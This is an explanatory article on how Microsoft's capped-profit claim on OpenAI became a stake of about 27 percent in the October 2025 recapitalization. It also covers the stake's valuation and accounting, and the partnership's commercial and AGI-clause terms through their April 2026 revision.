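# Microsoft's stake in OpenAI after the October 2025 recapitalization

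## Microsoft's original claim on OpenAI and the negotiations over converting it

Microsoft is the largest outside investor in OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization in which everyone with a claim on its for-profit arm exchanged that claim for shares in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit corporation whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' financial interests. Microsoft received roughly 27 percent of the new company, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it.

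Before the October 2025 recapitalization, Microsoft owned no ordinary shares in OpenAI. It had paid for a right to future profits, up to a limit, and a set of commercial rights. The two companies negotiated for about a year over what would replace them.

Much of the public evidence about the old arrangement comes from a trial in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging they had abandoned the nonprofit's mission for private gain. An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that verdict on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the verdict was about the filing deadline, it did not establish whether witnesses' testimony about the contracts was accurate.

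### The capped-profit company and what Microsoft bought

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. OpenAI (2024) reports $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. The lab's aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than it could expect to raise from donors.

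In a post of 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) described a new capped-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling each negotiated in advance. Anything above the ceilings belonged to the nonprofit. The ceiling for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected later investors to get lower multiples. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote on payouts to investors. Investors also signed a statement that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their money.

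Four months later, in July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). It added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, according to Quartz (2026). These sums are commitments, which Microsoft paid out over years. It first disclosed the $13 billion total in October 2024, as GeekWire noted at the time. It had funded $11.6 billion of that by 30 September 2025, according to a Microsoft filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. Some press accounts put the total at $13.75 billion. The difference matches the $750 million that Microsoft reportedly put into a separate OpenAI funding round in October 2024.

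Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in court in May 2026 that Microsoft received in return OpenAI's know-how and an "exclusive" licence to use and sell its technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell it too (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). He also said that Microsoft could place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and had a say in "major decisions" that affected Microsoft's ability to commercialize the technology. Money came back to Microsoft through OpenAI's payments for Azure, a contractual share of OpenAI's income, and the capped return on the investment. The Decoder, summarizing a report by The Information, put the contractual share at 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue. This share is separate from any return on the investment, and the later negotiations treated it that way.

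In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo projecting a capped return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported from the courtroom. That is about seven times the investment, far below the hundredfold cap for the first investors. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that the contract called the $92 billion a "target redemption amount" and raised it with inflation, plus a further 20 percent a year from 2025, until OpenAI had paid it. Four 20 percent increases would have taken it to about $191 billion.

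This affects how much the nonprofit stood to receive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, added up the targets of everyone with a claim under the 2023 terms and got $275 billion. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion of that, or about 2.2 percent. Its main potential gain was the residual, the profit left after OpenAI had met all the targets. If OpenAI had eventually distributed $500 billion, the original targets would have left $225 billion for the nonprofit. If the whole $275 billion had grown by 20 percent four times, to about $570 billion, the same distribution would have left no residual. When questioned about this, Nadella replied that the return could just as easily have been zero.

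### The AGI clause

Microsoft's commercial rights also excluded technology that counted as AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this limit to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a repost of an item from The Verge.

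That definition includes no test for whether AGI has been reached. The decision lay with OpenAI's board, which could cut off Microsoft's access by determining that the company had reached AGI. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

The $10 billion investment of 2023 added a second trigger, "Sufficient AGI". The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled, even if it had not yet earned them. Microsoft had to approve the board's method for determining this.

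Reports of the threshold vary. In December 2024, The Information put it at about $100 billion, the total due to OpenAI's earliest investors. Its 2025 report gave $92 billion as Microsoft's own entitlement at the time of the deal. Schizer's figure of $275 billion covers every target. The clause depended on a capability, so the common claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as $100 billion in profit is imprecise. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit before 2029, according to an earlier article in The Decoder, so a board that invoked the clause in 2025 would have been relying on a forecast.

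How much Microsoft stood to lose is less clear than most coverage suggests. According to Piedmont Exedra's report of the trial, Microsoft had no rights to post-AGI technology until 2025. But Luciano-Adams, covering the same day in court, reports that Musk's lawyer said the 2023 agreement already included AGI, and in December 2024 a source had told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. One guess that might reconcile these accounts is that after 2023 a "Sufficient AGI" finding would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity but left it some access. Microsoft's efforts to remove the clause in 2025 suggest that its executives thought the clause could still hurt the company.

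### Why OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to remove the caps. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the company was losing about $5 billion a year on revenue of $3.7 billion and had just raised money at a valuation of $157 billion. OpenAI said it wanted the change because investors providing this much capital wanted conventional equity.

OpenAI could not issue that equity without its existing investors' agreement, because they held contractual claims on future profits, and turning those claims into shares meant replacing the contracts. Only OpenAI insiders, Microsoft and other early investors had a direct say in approving the restructuring, according to two people quoted in a Bloomberg story that The Edge Singapore carried in May 2025. The Decoder goes further, describing Microsoft as holding a veto.

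New investors, meanwhile, had tied their money to the outcome. Altman said in May 2025 that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was ready to go ahead with its full $30 billion. That October, SoftBank reportedly approved $22.5 billion on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Delay therefore put OpenAI's funding at risk, while Microsoft had much less to lose because its existing contract ran to 2030.

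### The talks, October 2024 to October 2025

The two companies were already negotiating the size of Microsoft's stake when Fortune wrote about them on 18 October 2024. On 27 December, OpenAI published its first plan to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would give up control to the new corporation, which would "run and control" OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

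Microsoft made the first public concession, on computing capacity. On 21 January 2025 it announced that its exclusivity over new capacity would become a right of first refusal. OpenAI could look elsewhere for additional capacity, but Microsoft would have the first chance to supply it. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The other terms were to stay in place until 2030, including Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, the revenue sharing, and Azure's exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

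On 5 May, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation and become a large shareholder in it. This reversed the central point of the December plan, but OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. Altman wrote to employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He argued that capped profits had made sense when a single AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but that this was no longer the case.

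Microsoft had not agreed. The following day, *Microsoft Is Key Holdout for OpenAI Restructuring Plan* (2025), a Bloomberg story carried by Advisor Perspectives, cited several unnamed people who called the company the biggest holdout among investors. They said it wanted to be sure any new structure protected its investment.

The argument broke into the open in June, almost entirely through anonymous sources. The reported disputes were these:

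| Subject | What the press reported in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Size of the stake | The Financial Times reported that the companies were discussing anything from 20 to 49 percent. |
| AGI clause | The Information reported that Microsoft wanted it gone and that OpenAI refused. One possible compromise was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold. |
| Access to technology | The Information reported that Microsoft wanted its intellectual property rights to run beyond 2030. |
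| Revenue share | The Information reported that OpenAI wanted to pay less than 20 percent. |

Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks with OpenAI over equity disagreement* relays a wide range for the stake. The width is understandable, because a capped claim that grows by 20 percent a year, on profits that may never arrive, has no obvious equivalent in shares. The number of shares depends on how much profit one expects and when, and the two sides had good reason to expect different things.

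Altman and Nadella also disagreed about AGI. Altman was suggesting that it was near. According to The Information, Nadella dismissed such talk as hype and proposed 10 percent annual growth in the world economy as the real test. If Nadella believed that, he would have thought the AGI clause unlikely to take effect before 2030 if interpreted honestly, and the risk for Microsoft was that OpenAI's board would interpret it differently. The companies also remained at odds over cloud computing, as OpenAI had turned to Oracle and Google for servers while its API was still tied to Azure.

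Each side also signalled that it had an alternative. The Wall Street Journal reported on 16 June that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the contract (Reuters, *OpenAI executives have discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behavior, WSJ reports*, 2025). The Journal's sources called this a "nuclear option" (Thurrott, *OpenAI May Raise the Antitrust Weapon Against its Partner Microsoft*). Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to abandon the talks and rely on its existing contract until 2030 (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft prepared to abandon high stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports*, 2025). Microsoft's threat looks more credible because Microsoft could carry it out by doing nothing. An antitrust complaint would have taken time that OpenAI did not have and targeted the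 company whose approval it was seeking.

Neither side carried out its threat. On 11 September the companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding on the next phase of their partnership. OpenAI said the same day that the nonprofit would hold a stake worth $100 billion in the new corporation, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Financial Details of Restructuring Plan, New Deal With Microsoft* (2025). The binding contract, which the companies call the definitive agreement, followed on 28 October, when OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft supported the formation of the public benefit corporation and the recapitalization.

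### Whether Microsoft was the main obstacle

On the day the recapitalization was completed, Fortune's *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) said that the talks with Microsoft "had been OpenAI's main obstacle". This view had good grounds, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft withheld it for months and could have kept doing so without serious harm to itself.

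The attorneys general were also involved during these months, however. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, told Fortune that the state's investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it began in the spring of 2024, well before OpenAI published any plan. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said that OpenAI had talked with both offices for nearly a year and had made several changes as a result. OpenAI made the largest change to the plan in this period, leaving the nonprofit in control, after talks with the states, and none of Microsoft's reported demands concerned that change. Bonta's office could also have opposed the recapitalization in court, and announced only on 28 October that it would not.

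The timing in the autumn does not settle the matter, because during the almost seven weeks between the memorandum and completion, the lawyers had to turn a non-binding text into a contract and the states had to finish their reviews. Bloomberg's narrower description from May, that Microsoft was the biggest holdout *among investors*, fits the evidence better than Fortune's. OpenAI needed Microsoft to give up its old claim and the attorneys general not to sue, and neither had made a binding commitment until late October 2025.

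## How the claim became a stake of about 27 percent, and what it is worth

OpenAI valued Microsoft's new holding of roughly 27 percent at about $135 billion. Outsiders can check the arithmetic of this result but not the reasoning behind it, because the companies did not publish the formula that turned the old claim into shares.

### From a capped claim to shares

The recapitalization abolished the profit targets, including Microsoft's $92 billion target, and the nonprofit's right to everything above them. All holders instead received shares that OpenAI's *Our structure* describes as "the same type of traditional stock", which rises in value proportionally for everyone who owns it.

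The shares pay Microsoft more than the old claim if OpenAI does very well, and there is no limit on what they can pay. Roughly, 27 percent of all payouts exceeds $92 billion once OpenAI has paid out about $341 billion in total. If the target had first grown to $191 billion, that total would be about $707 billion. Below those levels, the old claim might have paid more, depending on the order in which investors were paid. Microsoft's percentage also falls whenever OpenAI issues new shares to somebody else, a weakness the old claim didn't have.

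The nonprofit received 26 percent of the company, although its old target was only 2.2 percent of Schizer's $275 billion total for all holders. Its right to everything above the targets presumably accounts for much of the difference, and pricing that right requires a forecast of OpenAI's profits far into the future. Microsoft's $92 billion target was about 33 percent of the total, close to the 32.5 percent stake that OpenAI says Microsoft had before the effect of recent funding rounds. Since the nonprofit's share was so far out of proportion to its target, this match is probably a coincidence. According to OpenAI, independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously.

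### What the 27 percent counts

OpenAI states the 27 percent on an "as-converted diluted basis". "As-converted" means counting every security that can be exchanged for ordinary shares as if its holder had already exchanged it. "Diluted" means also counting share awards that employees have not yet received in full, which makes the total larger and Microsoft's percentage smaller.

At closing, Microsoft held about 27 percent, the OpenAI Foundation 26 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The announced values of Microsoft's stake ($135 billion) and the Foundation's ($130 billion) both imply that the whole company was worth $500 billion. At that valuation, the employees and other investors held about $235 billion.

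Microsoft's two percentages can also be used to estimate how much of OpenAI the recent investors had bought. If Microsoft's stake fell from 32.5 to 27 percent only because others bought new shares, it shrank to 83 percent of its former size, and the new investors took the other 17 percent of the company. That would leave about 30 percent for employees and earlier investors. Because the 27 percent is rounded, the new investors' share could be anywhere from about 15 to 18.5 percent. OpenAI also calls the 32.5 percent "as-converted" without adding "diluted", so part of the fall may come from counting employee awards in only one of the figures.

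The $135 billion is a little over ten times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed, and between 11 and 12 times the $11.6 billion it had paid in by the end of September 2025. On an earnings call the day after the announcement, Microsoft told investors it had "roughly 10Xed" its investment. This was a gain on paper, since Microsoft had sold none of its stake and OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded.

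### The Foundation's warrant

Besides its shares, the Foundation holds a warrant, a contractual right to obtain more shares later. It will receive them if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. The further the price is above that threshold on that date, the more shares the Foundation receives. If the price passed the threshold earlier but fell back below it by then, the Foundation would apparently receive nothing from the warrant.

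OpenAI also calls the condition a "valuation milestone", but selling new shares for cash raises a company's valuation without necessarily raising its share price. If the starting point is the October 2025 price, a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The company would then be worth $5 trillion if it had issued no more shares, and more if it had. In its description, OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but does not give the threshold in dollars or the number of shares.

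OpenAI says the warrant does not dilute anyone today, and the stakes of 27, 26 and 47 percent add up to 100 without it. Any shares issued under the warrant would reduce Microsoft's percentage when each share was worth the most.

Critics thought the nonprofit had received too little. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to OpenAI's future profits and was giving them up for a minority stake and a warrant of unknown size. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he thought a fair exchange would have left it with more than half the shares.

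On Schizer's figures, if OpenAI had eventually distributed $2 trillion under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received about 86 percent of it with targets of $275 billion, and more than 70 percent if the targets had first grown to $570 billion. If OpenAI had distributed only $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received less than half with the lower targets and nothing with the higher ones. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore strong if one expects OpenAI to earn trillions fairly soon, and weaker if one expects smaller or much later profits. These calculations leave out investors who joined after 2023, whose claims would have reduced the nonprofit's share.

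### Why Microsoft's accounts look different

Microsoft's balance sheet records the stake at far less than $135 billion. Microsoft has influence over OpenAI but does not control it, since the Foundation appoints the directors, and American accounting rules generally require the equity method for such holdings. Under this method, Microsoft starts with what it paid, adds its share of OpenAI's profits and subtracts its share of the losses. The result, called the carrying value, can be far from what a buyer would pay.

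According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft accounts for its stake using a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. Each quarter, it works out how much it would receive if OpenAI closed down and distributed its net assets at the values in its books. The change since the previous quarter is Microsoft's profit or loss, so its share of OpenAI's losses is not necessarily 27 percent.

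This undermines a widely repeated estimate of OpenAI's losses. Windows Central reported that OpenAI might have lost $11.5 billion in the quarter to September 2025, which is Microsoft's $3.1 billion loss on the investment divided by 27 percent. OpenAI may well have lost about that much, but the division does not establish it, because Microsoft did not calculate its loss as a fixed percentage of OpenAI's, the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure, and the 27 percent dates from October, after the quarter ended.

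Microsoft says it uses this method because its "liquidation rights and priorities differ from our underlying ownership interest". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that all holders now own the same type of stock. If every share were identical, an owner of 27 percent would receive 27 percent in a liquidation, and there would be nothing to convert. Perhaps Microsoft holds convertible shares that give it priority if OpenAI fails and otherwise gain value like everyone else's. This is only an inference from the accounting language, but if it is right, Microsoft kept some of the protection its old claim gave it.

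Under the equity method, an investor can also record a profit while the company it has invested in is losing money. Suppose a company has net assets of $10 billion and an investor carries its 30 percent stake at $3 billion. New shareholders then pay the company $10 billion for a 10 percent stake. Net assets rise to $20 billion, and the investor's stake falls to 27 percent, which is now worth $5.4 billion on the company's books. The investor records a dilution gain of $2.4 billion, although it has sold nothing and received no cash. (Microsoft's method does not use simple percentages as this example does.) Such a gain arises whenever a company issues shares at a price above the value at which the investor carries its own shares.

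The recapitalization had a large effect on Microsoft's reported profit. For that quarter, Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $38.5 billion, or $30.9 billion without OpenAI, so the investment added about $7.6 billion after tax. In the previous quarter, it had reduced net income by $3.1 billion.

Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports net gains of $6.5 billion before tax from investments in OpenAI in the year to June 2026, mainly because of the dilution gain. After tax, the gains were $5.0 billion, or $0.67 a share. In the previous year, Microsoft recorded net losses of $4.8 billion on them before tax. The tax on the dilution gain is also largely a bookkeeping entry, because Microsoft (2026) lists it as deferred tax, which a company records now and pays later.

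Microsoft's equity-method investments, including OpenAI, totaled $12.0 billion at the end of June 2026, up from $6.0 billion a year earlier. The carrying value of the OpenAI stake was therefore at most about a tenth of the $135 billion announced in October 2025.

In the quarter to September 2026, the investment added $207 million to net income, or $0.03 a share, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. OpenAI may still have been unprofitable, because a further dilution gain could have outweighed Microsoft's share of its losses. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) puts Microsoft's revenue from sales to OpenAI, which is separate from this investment income, at $10 billion for the same quarter.

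### The stake after the funding rounds of 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI completed a much larger funding round. *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the round raised $122 billion and that investors then valued the company at roughly $850 billion. Other accounts give $852 billion. On these figures the new money bought about 14 percent of OpenAI, so Microsoft's stake should have fallen from 27 to about 23 percent if it bought none of the new shares.

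Microsoft's filings show a smaller and later fall. Its quarterly report still put the stake at about 27 percent at the end of March, according to a summary on bubbles.town. Its annual report puts the stake at about 25 percent at the end of June, and Microsoft attributes the year's decline to the recapitalization and "other funding activity".

The March figure is easier to explain. The round closed that month, so OpenAI may not yet have issued the shares. Microsoft's accounting policy also allows it to record such investments up to three months late if it lacks the information.

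The June figure is harder to explain. The fall from 27 to 25 percent implies that new shareholders had received about 7 percent of the company, half of what the full round should have given them. Rounding could raise this to 11 percent at most, which is still too little. Microsoft does not appear to have kept its stake at 25 percent by investing in the round. That would have taken about $16 billion, but its reported funding commitments to OpenAI remained at $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion. It is more likely that OpenAI had issued only part of the new shares by June, or that the two companies count shares differently. If OpenAI still had new shares to issue, Microsoft's percentage would keep falling as it issued them.

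In June 2026 OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of the registration document that American regulators require before a public listing, but said it had not decided on the timing, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. It later postponed the listing and turned to private investors again. A Bloomberg report relayed in 金融界's *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026) put the amount raised by early November at about $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with a possible total of $20 billion. OpenAI had first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but scaled this back after a sell-off in AI stocks. By 12 November it had raised $15 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

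Bloomberg's list of investors does not include Microsoft. Even so, the round hardly affects its percentage, because $20 billion buys only about 1.6 percent of a company at that price. The valuation matters far more:

| Date | Microsoft's stake | Valuation of OpenAI | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 27% | $500 billion | $135 billion (announced) |
| June 2026 | about 25% | $852 billion, from the March round | $213 billion (calculation) |
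| November 2026 | about 25%, if unchanged since June | $1.25 trillion | $313 billion (calculation) |

The November value could be too high. If the March round eventually dilutes Microsoft in full and the November round reaches $20 billion, the stake falls to just under 23 percent, worth about $285 billion. Both calculations also treat all shares as equally valuable, although new investors may have paid for rights that older shares lack. If Microsoft neither bought nor sold shares, the calculations imply that OpenAI's share price had slightly more than doubled since October 2025, far short of the tenfold rise that the Foundation's warrant requires.

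A listing would give the stake a daily market price and require OpenAI to publish how many shares its largest holders own. It would also dilute Microsoft again if OpenAI sold new shares. Microsoft's balance sheet might still show only a small part of the market value, because the equity method can also apply to listed companies while the investor has significant influence over them.

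## The commercial terms agreed with the stake, and their revision in April 2026

Microsoft's support for the recapitalization came with a new commercial contract, the definitive agreement of 28 October 2025. It governs how long Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology, what OpenAI pays Microsoft, and which other cloud companies OpenAI can work with. The companies have published only summaries, which omit most of the definitions and amounts. In April 2026 they revised several of the agreement's most valuable terms.

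### Rights to models, products and research

Microsoft's earlier rights ran to 2030, and accounts differ on whether they covered AGI. Under the October agreement, OpenAI licenses its models and products to Microsoft through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This favoured Microsoft, which gained two more years of access and no longer had to fear losing OpenAI's best models just as they became most valuable. The companies did not define the guardrails or explain how they fit with the power of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a model's release.

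Until AGI, the licence was also exclusive, and Azure had exclusive rights to OpenAI's API. Both terms carried over from the old contract.

Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods, the confidential methods used to develop its models, for a shorter term. These rights would last until an expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The old contract also ended in 2030, so the new terms gave Microsoft no extra time, and OpenAI could expect to keep any methods it developed after the rights expired to itself.

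OpenAI counts models meant only for research or internal use as research. It does not count the architecture, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running and fine-tuning its other models, so Microsoft's rights to these outlast its rights to research. The more natural reading of the announcement is that Microsoft has rights to research models until the research term ends, although Nolan wrote that it would not get their weights at all. Once that term ends, OpenAI could apparently withhold a powerful model from Microsoft by using it only internally, even while the licence for models and products was still running.

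### The panel that must verify AGI

From October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Nolan called this a win for Microsoft, which had reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board no longer has sole power to declare AGI. More exactly, OpenAI still makes the declaration, but the panel can refuse to confirm it. Nothing in the published terms allows the panel or Microsoft to start the process. OpenAI therefore kept control of the timing, although it would have had little reason to wait, because most of the consequences of a verified declaration favoured it.

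The companies have not said publicly who appoints the panel, how many members it has, what evidence it must consider or how long it may take. If the contract still uses the definition of AGI from OpenAI's charter, the panel would also have to devise its own test for whether a system meets it. The October announcement does not mention "Sufficient AGI", the profit-based trigger from 2023, so it is unclear whether the October agreement kept that trigger.

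### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI itself

The October agreement allows Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. OpenAI's announcement says Microsoft can "now" do this, which implies the old contract restricted it. The new term favoured Microsoft, which could reduce its dependence on OpenAI while keeping access to OpenAI's models.

Under the one remaining limit, Microsoft's models are subject to "compute thresholds" if it uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI. These thresholds presumably cap the computing power Microsoft may use to train them. The companies described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they did not constrain Microsoft immediately.

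Microsoft has since released its own models, but they have not replaced OpenAI's. On an earnings call in April 2026, Microsoft (2026) presented a speech-to-text model and an image generator, and Nadella said the company was also "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their cost. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reports that Microsoft executive Jay Parikh told engineers that summer to use OpenAI's flagship model by default in GitHub Copilot, the company's coding assistant.

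### The revenue share and the Azure purchase

OpenAI was to keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft, reportedly at 20 percent, until the panel verified AGI, but it could spread the payments over a longer period. This let OpenAI keep more cash in the years when it was spending most heavily. Microsoft benefited because the published terms gave the revenue share no end date other than AGI, whereas the earlier arrangement ran to 2030. The contract may contain a final date that the companies left out of their summary.

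OpenAI also agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and in return Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing capacity. The companies gave no timetable for the purchases, which would take a little over six years at $40 billion a year.

The remaining terms mostly loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI:

| Subject | What changed in October 2025 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
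| Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run | OpenAI may release them if they meet unspecified "capability criteria". | OpenAI, since such models can reach users without Azure |
| US national security customers | OpenAI may give them API access on any cloud. | OpenAI, through an exception to Azure's exclusivity |
| Consumer hardware | Microsoft's licence no longer covers it. | OpenAI, which keeps its devices for itself |
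| Products developed with other companies | OpenAI may develop some jointly. API products must run on Azure, while others may run on any cloud. | Mainly OpenAI, although Microsoft kept the API business |

### What a verified AGI declaration in 2028 would have done

Suppose that OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had verified it at the end of 2028, with the October terms still in force.

| Term | Effect |
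|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | Microsoft would have kept its licence to models and products, including new ones, through 2032, but OpenAI could have licensed them to others. |
| Azure's API exclusivity | Ended. OpenAI could have sold API access through any cloud. |
| Research methods | Microsoft's rights would have ended two years early. |
| Revenue share | Ended for new revenue. OpenAI might still have owed delayed payments on earlier revenue. |
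| Compute thresholds | Ended, so Microsoft could have trained models of any size. |
| $250 billion Azure purchase | Continued, as far as the published terms show. |
| Microsoft's shares | Unaffected. |

The revenue share would probably have been Microsoft's largest direct loss. If OpenAI had earned $100 billion in each of the next two years, a 20 percent share would have brought Microsoft $40 billion by the end of 2030. The October agreement therefore left much of the reason for the old dispute over AGI in place. Microsoft no longer risked losing access to the models, but billions of dollars still depended on a panel's judgment about a loosely defined term.

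### The Amazon deal

The first public strain on the new contract came in February 2026, when OpenAI announced a $50 billion deal with Amazon, whose cloud business, AWS, competes with Microsoft's Azure. The same day, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the deal changed none of the October terms. They said Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were the same. They also said the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's income from partnerships with other cloud providers. Microsoft would therefore get a percentage of OpenAI's revenue from its work with Amazon too.

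The October announcement had referred to "Azure API exclusivity", but the February statement reserved only "stateless" APIs for Azure. A stateless API treats each request as new, so a customer's software has to resend the earlier part of a conversation every time. A stateful service keeps the earlier context, which is useful for AI agents that work on a task over hours or days. The two companies said that any stateless calls arising from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure, as would OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, its platform for business agents. They did not say that stateful services had to run on Azure.

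The October terms allowed "non-API products" on any cloud without defining them, which left room for a dispute. A stateful agent service that Amazon's customers reach through an interface could plausibly count as either an API or a non-API product. In March, Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over the Amazon deal, according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*.

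OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, also complained about the Microsoft partnership in a memo that leaked shortly before the April amendment. She wrote that it had been "foundational to our success" but had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". Many large companies already keep their data and software on AWS or another cloud and would rather buy AI there. Dresser called demand since the Amazon agreement "frankly staggering".

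### The amendment of 27 April 2026

The companies settled the question by removing the exclusivity. The amended agreement, announced on 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), lets OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

Microsoft is still OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and new products launch on Azure first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, both conditions must hold before OpenAI can launch elsewhere first, so if Azure lacked a capability, Microsoft could keep its priority by agreeing to build it. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrases the wording as "unable or unwilling", which would make either condition enough. The announcement also doesn't specify how long a product must be on Azure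 before OpenAI can offer it elsewhere, so it is unclear how much the head start is worth.

Under the April 2026 revision, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. The October announcement had not mentioned this share, which presumably came from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but only up to a total cap. The April announcement does not give its amount.

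As a result, most of the contractual consequences of declaring AGI disappeared. In the 2028 example, OpenAI would keep paying its revenue share for the two remaining years unless it had already reached the cap. A declaration also could not end Microsoft's exclusive licence or Azure's API exclusivity, because both had already ended.

The April announcement mentions neither the panel nor the research rights. An amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change, so Microsoft would probably still lose access to OpenAI's research methods if the panel verified AGI before the end of 2030. The compute thresholds probably remain in force for the same reason. Willison's description of the AGI clause as "now-deceased" is right about the revenue share and the exclusivity, but may be premature about research. The research provision could matter a great deal if Microsoft needed OpenAI's methods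 to build comparable models itself.

### Income from the contract and from the shares

For now, Microsoft earns far more from its contracts with OpenAI than from its stake. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share. Bishop reported that it recorded $10 billion in the following quarter, or about 11 percent of its total revenue. That is about two-thirds more than the quarterly average for the previous year.

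Over the same periods, the shares added $6.5 billion before tax, mostly from the one-time dilution gain, and $207 million after tax, none of it in cash. However, the contract figures are revenue before the cost of the data centres, chips and electricity behind them, so the comparison overstates how much more profitable the contract is. The shares could also become the larger source of value if Microsoft sold them at close to OpenAI's recent valuations.

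Microsoft does not disclose how much of the $24.1 billion comes from cloud services and how much from revenue share. According to The Next Web, much of it is OpenAI's bill for computing. The split matters because the revenue share, which costs Microsoft almost nothing to earn, now has a cap and an end date. Cloud services cost a lot to provide, but the revenue from them can continue for as long as OpenAI needs them. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, said he would view the revenue more favourably the more of it came from services.

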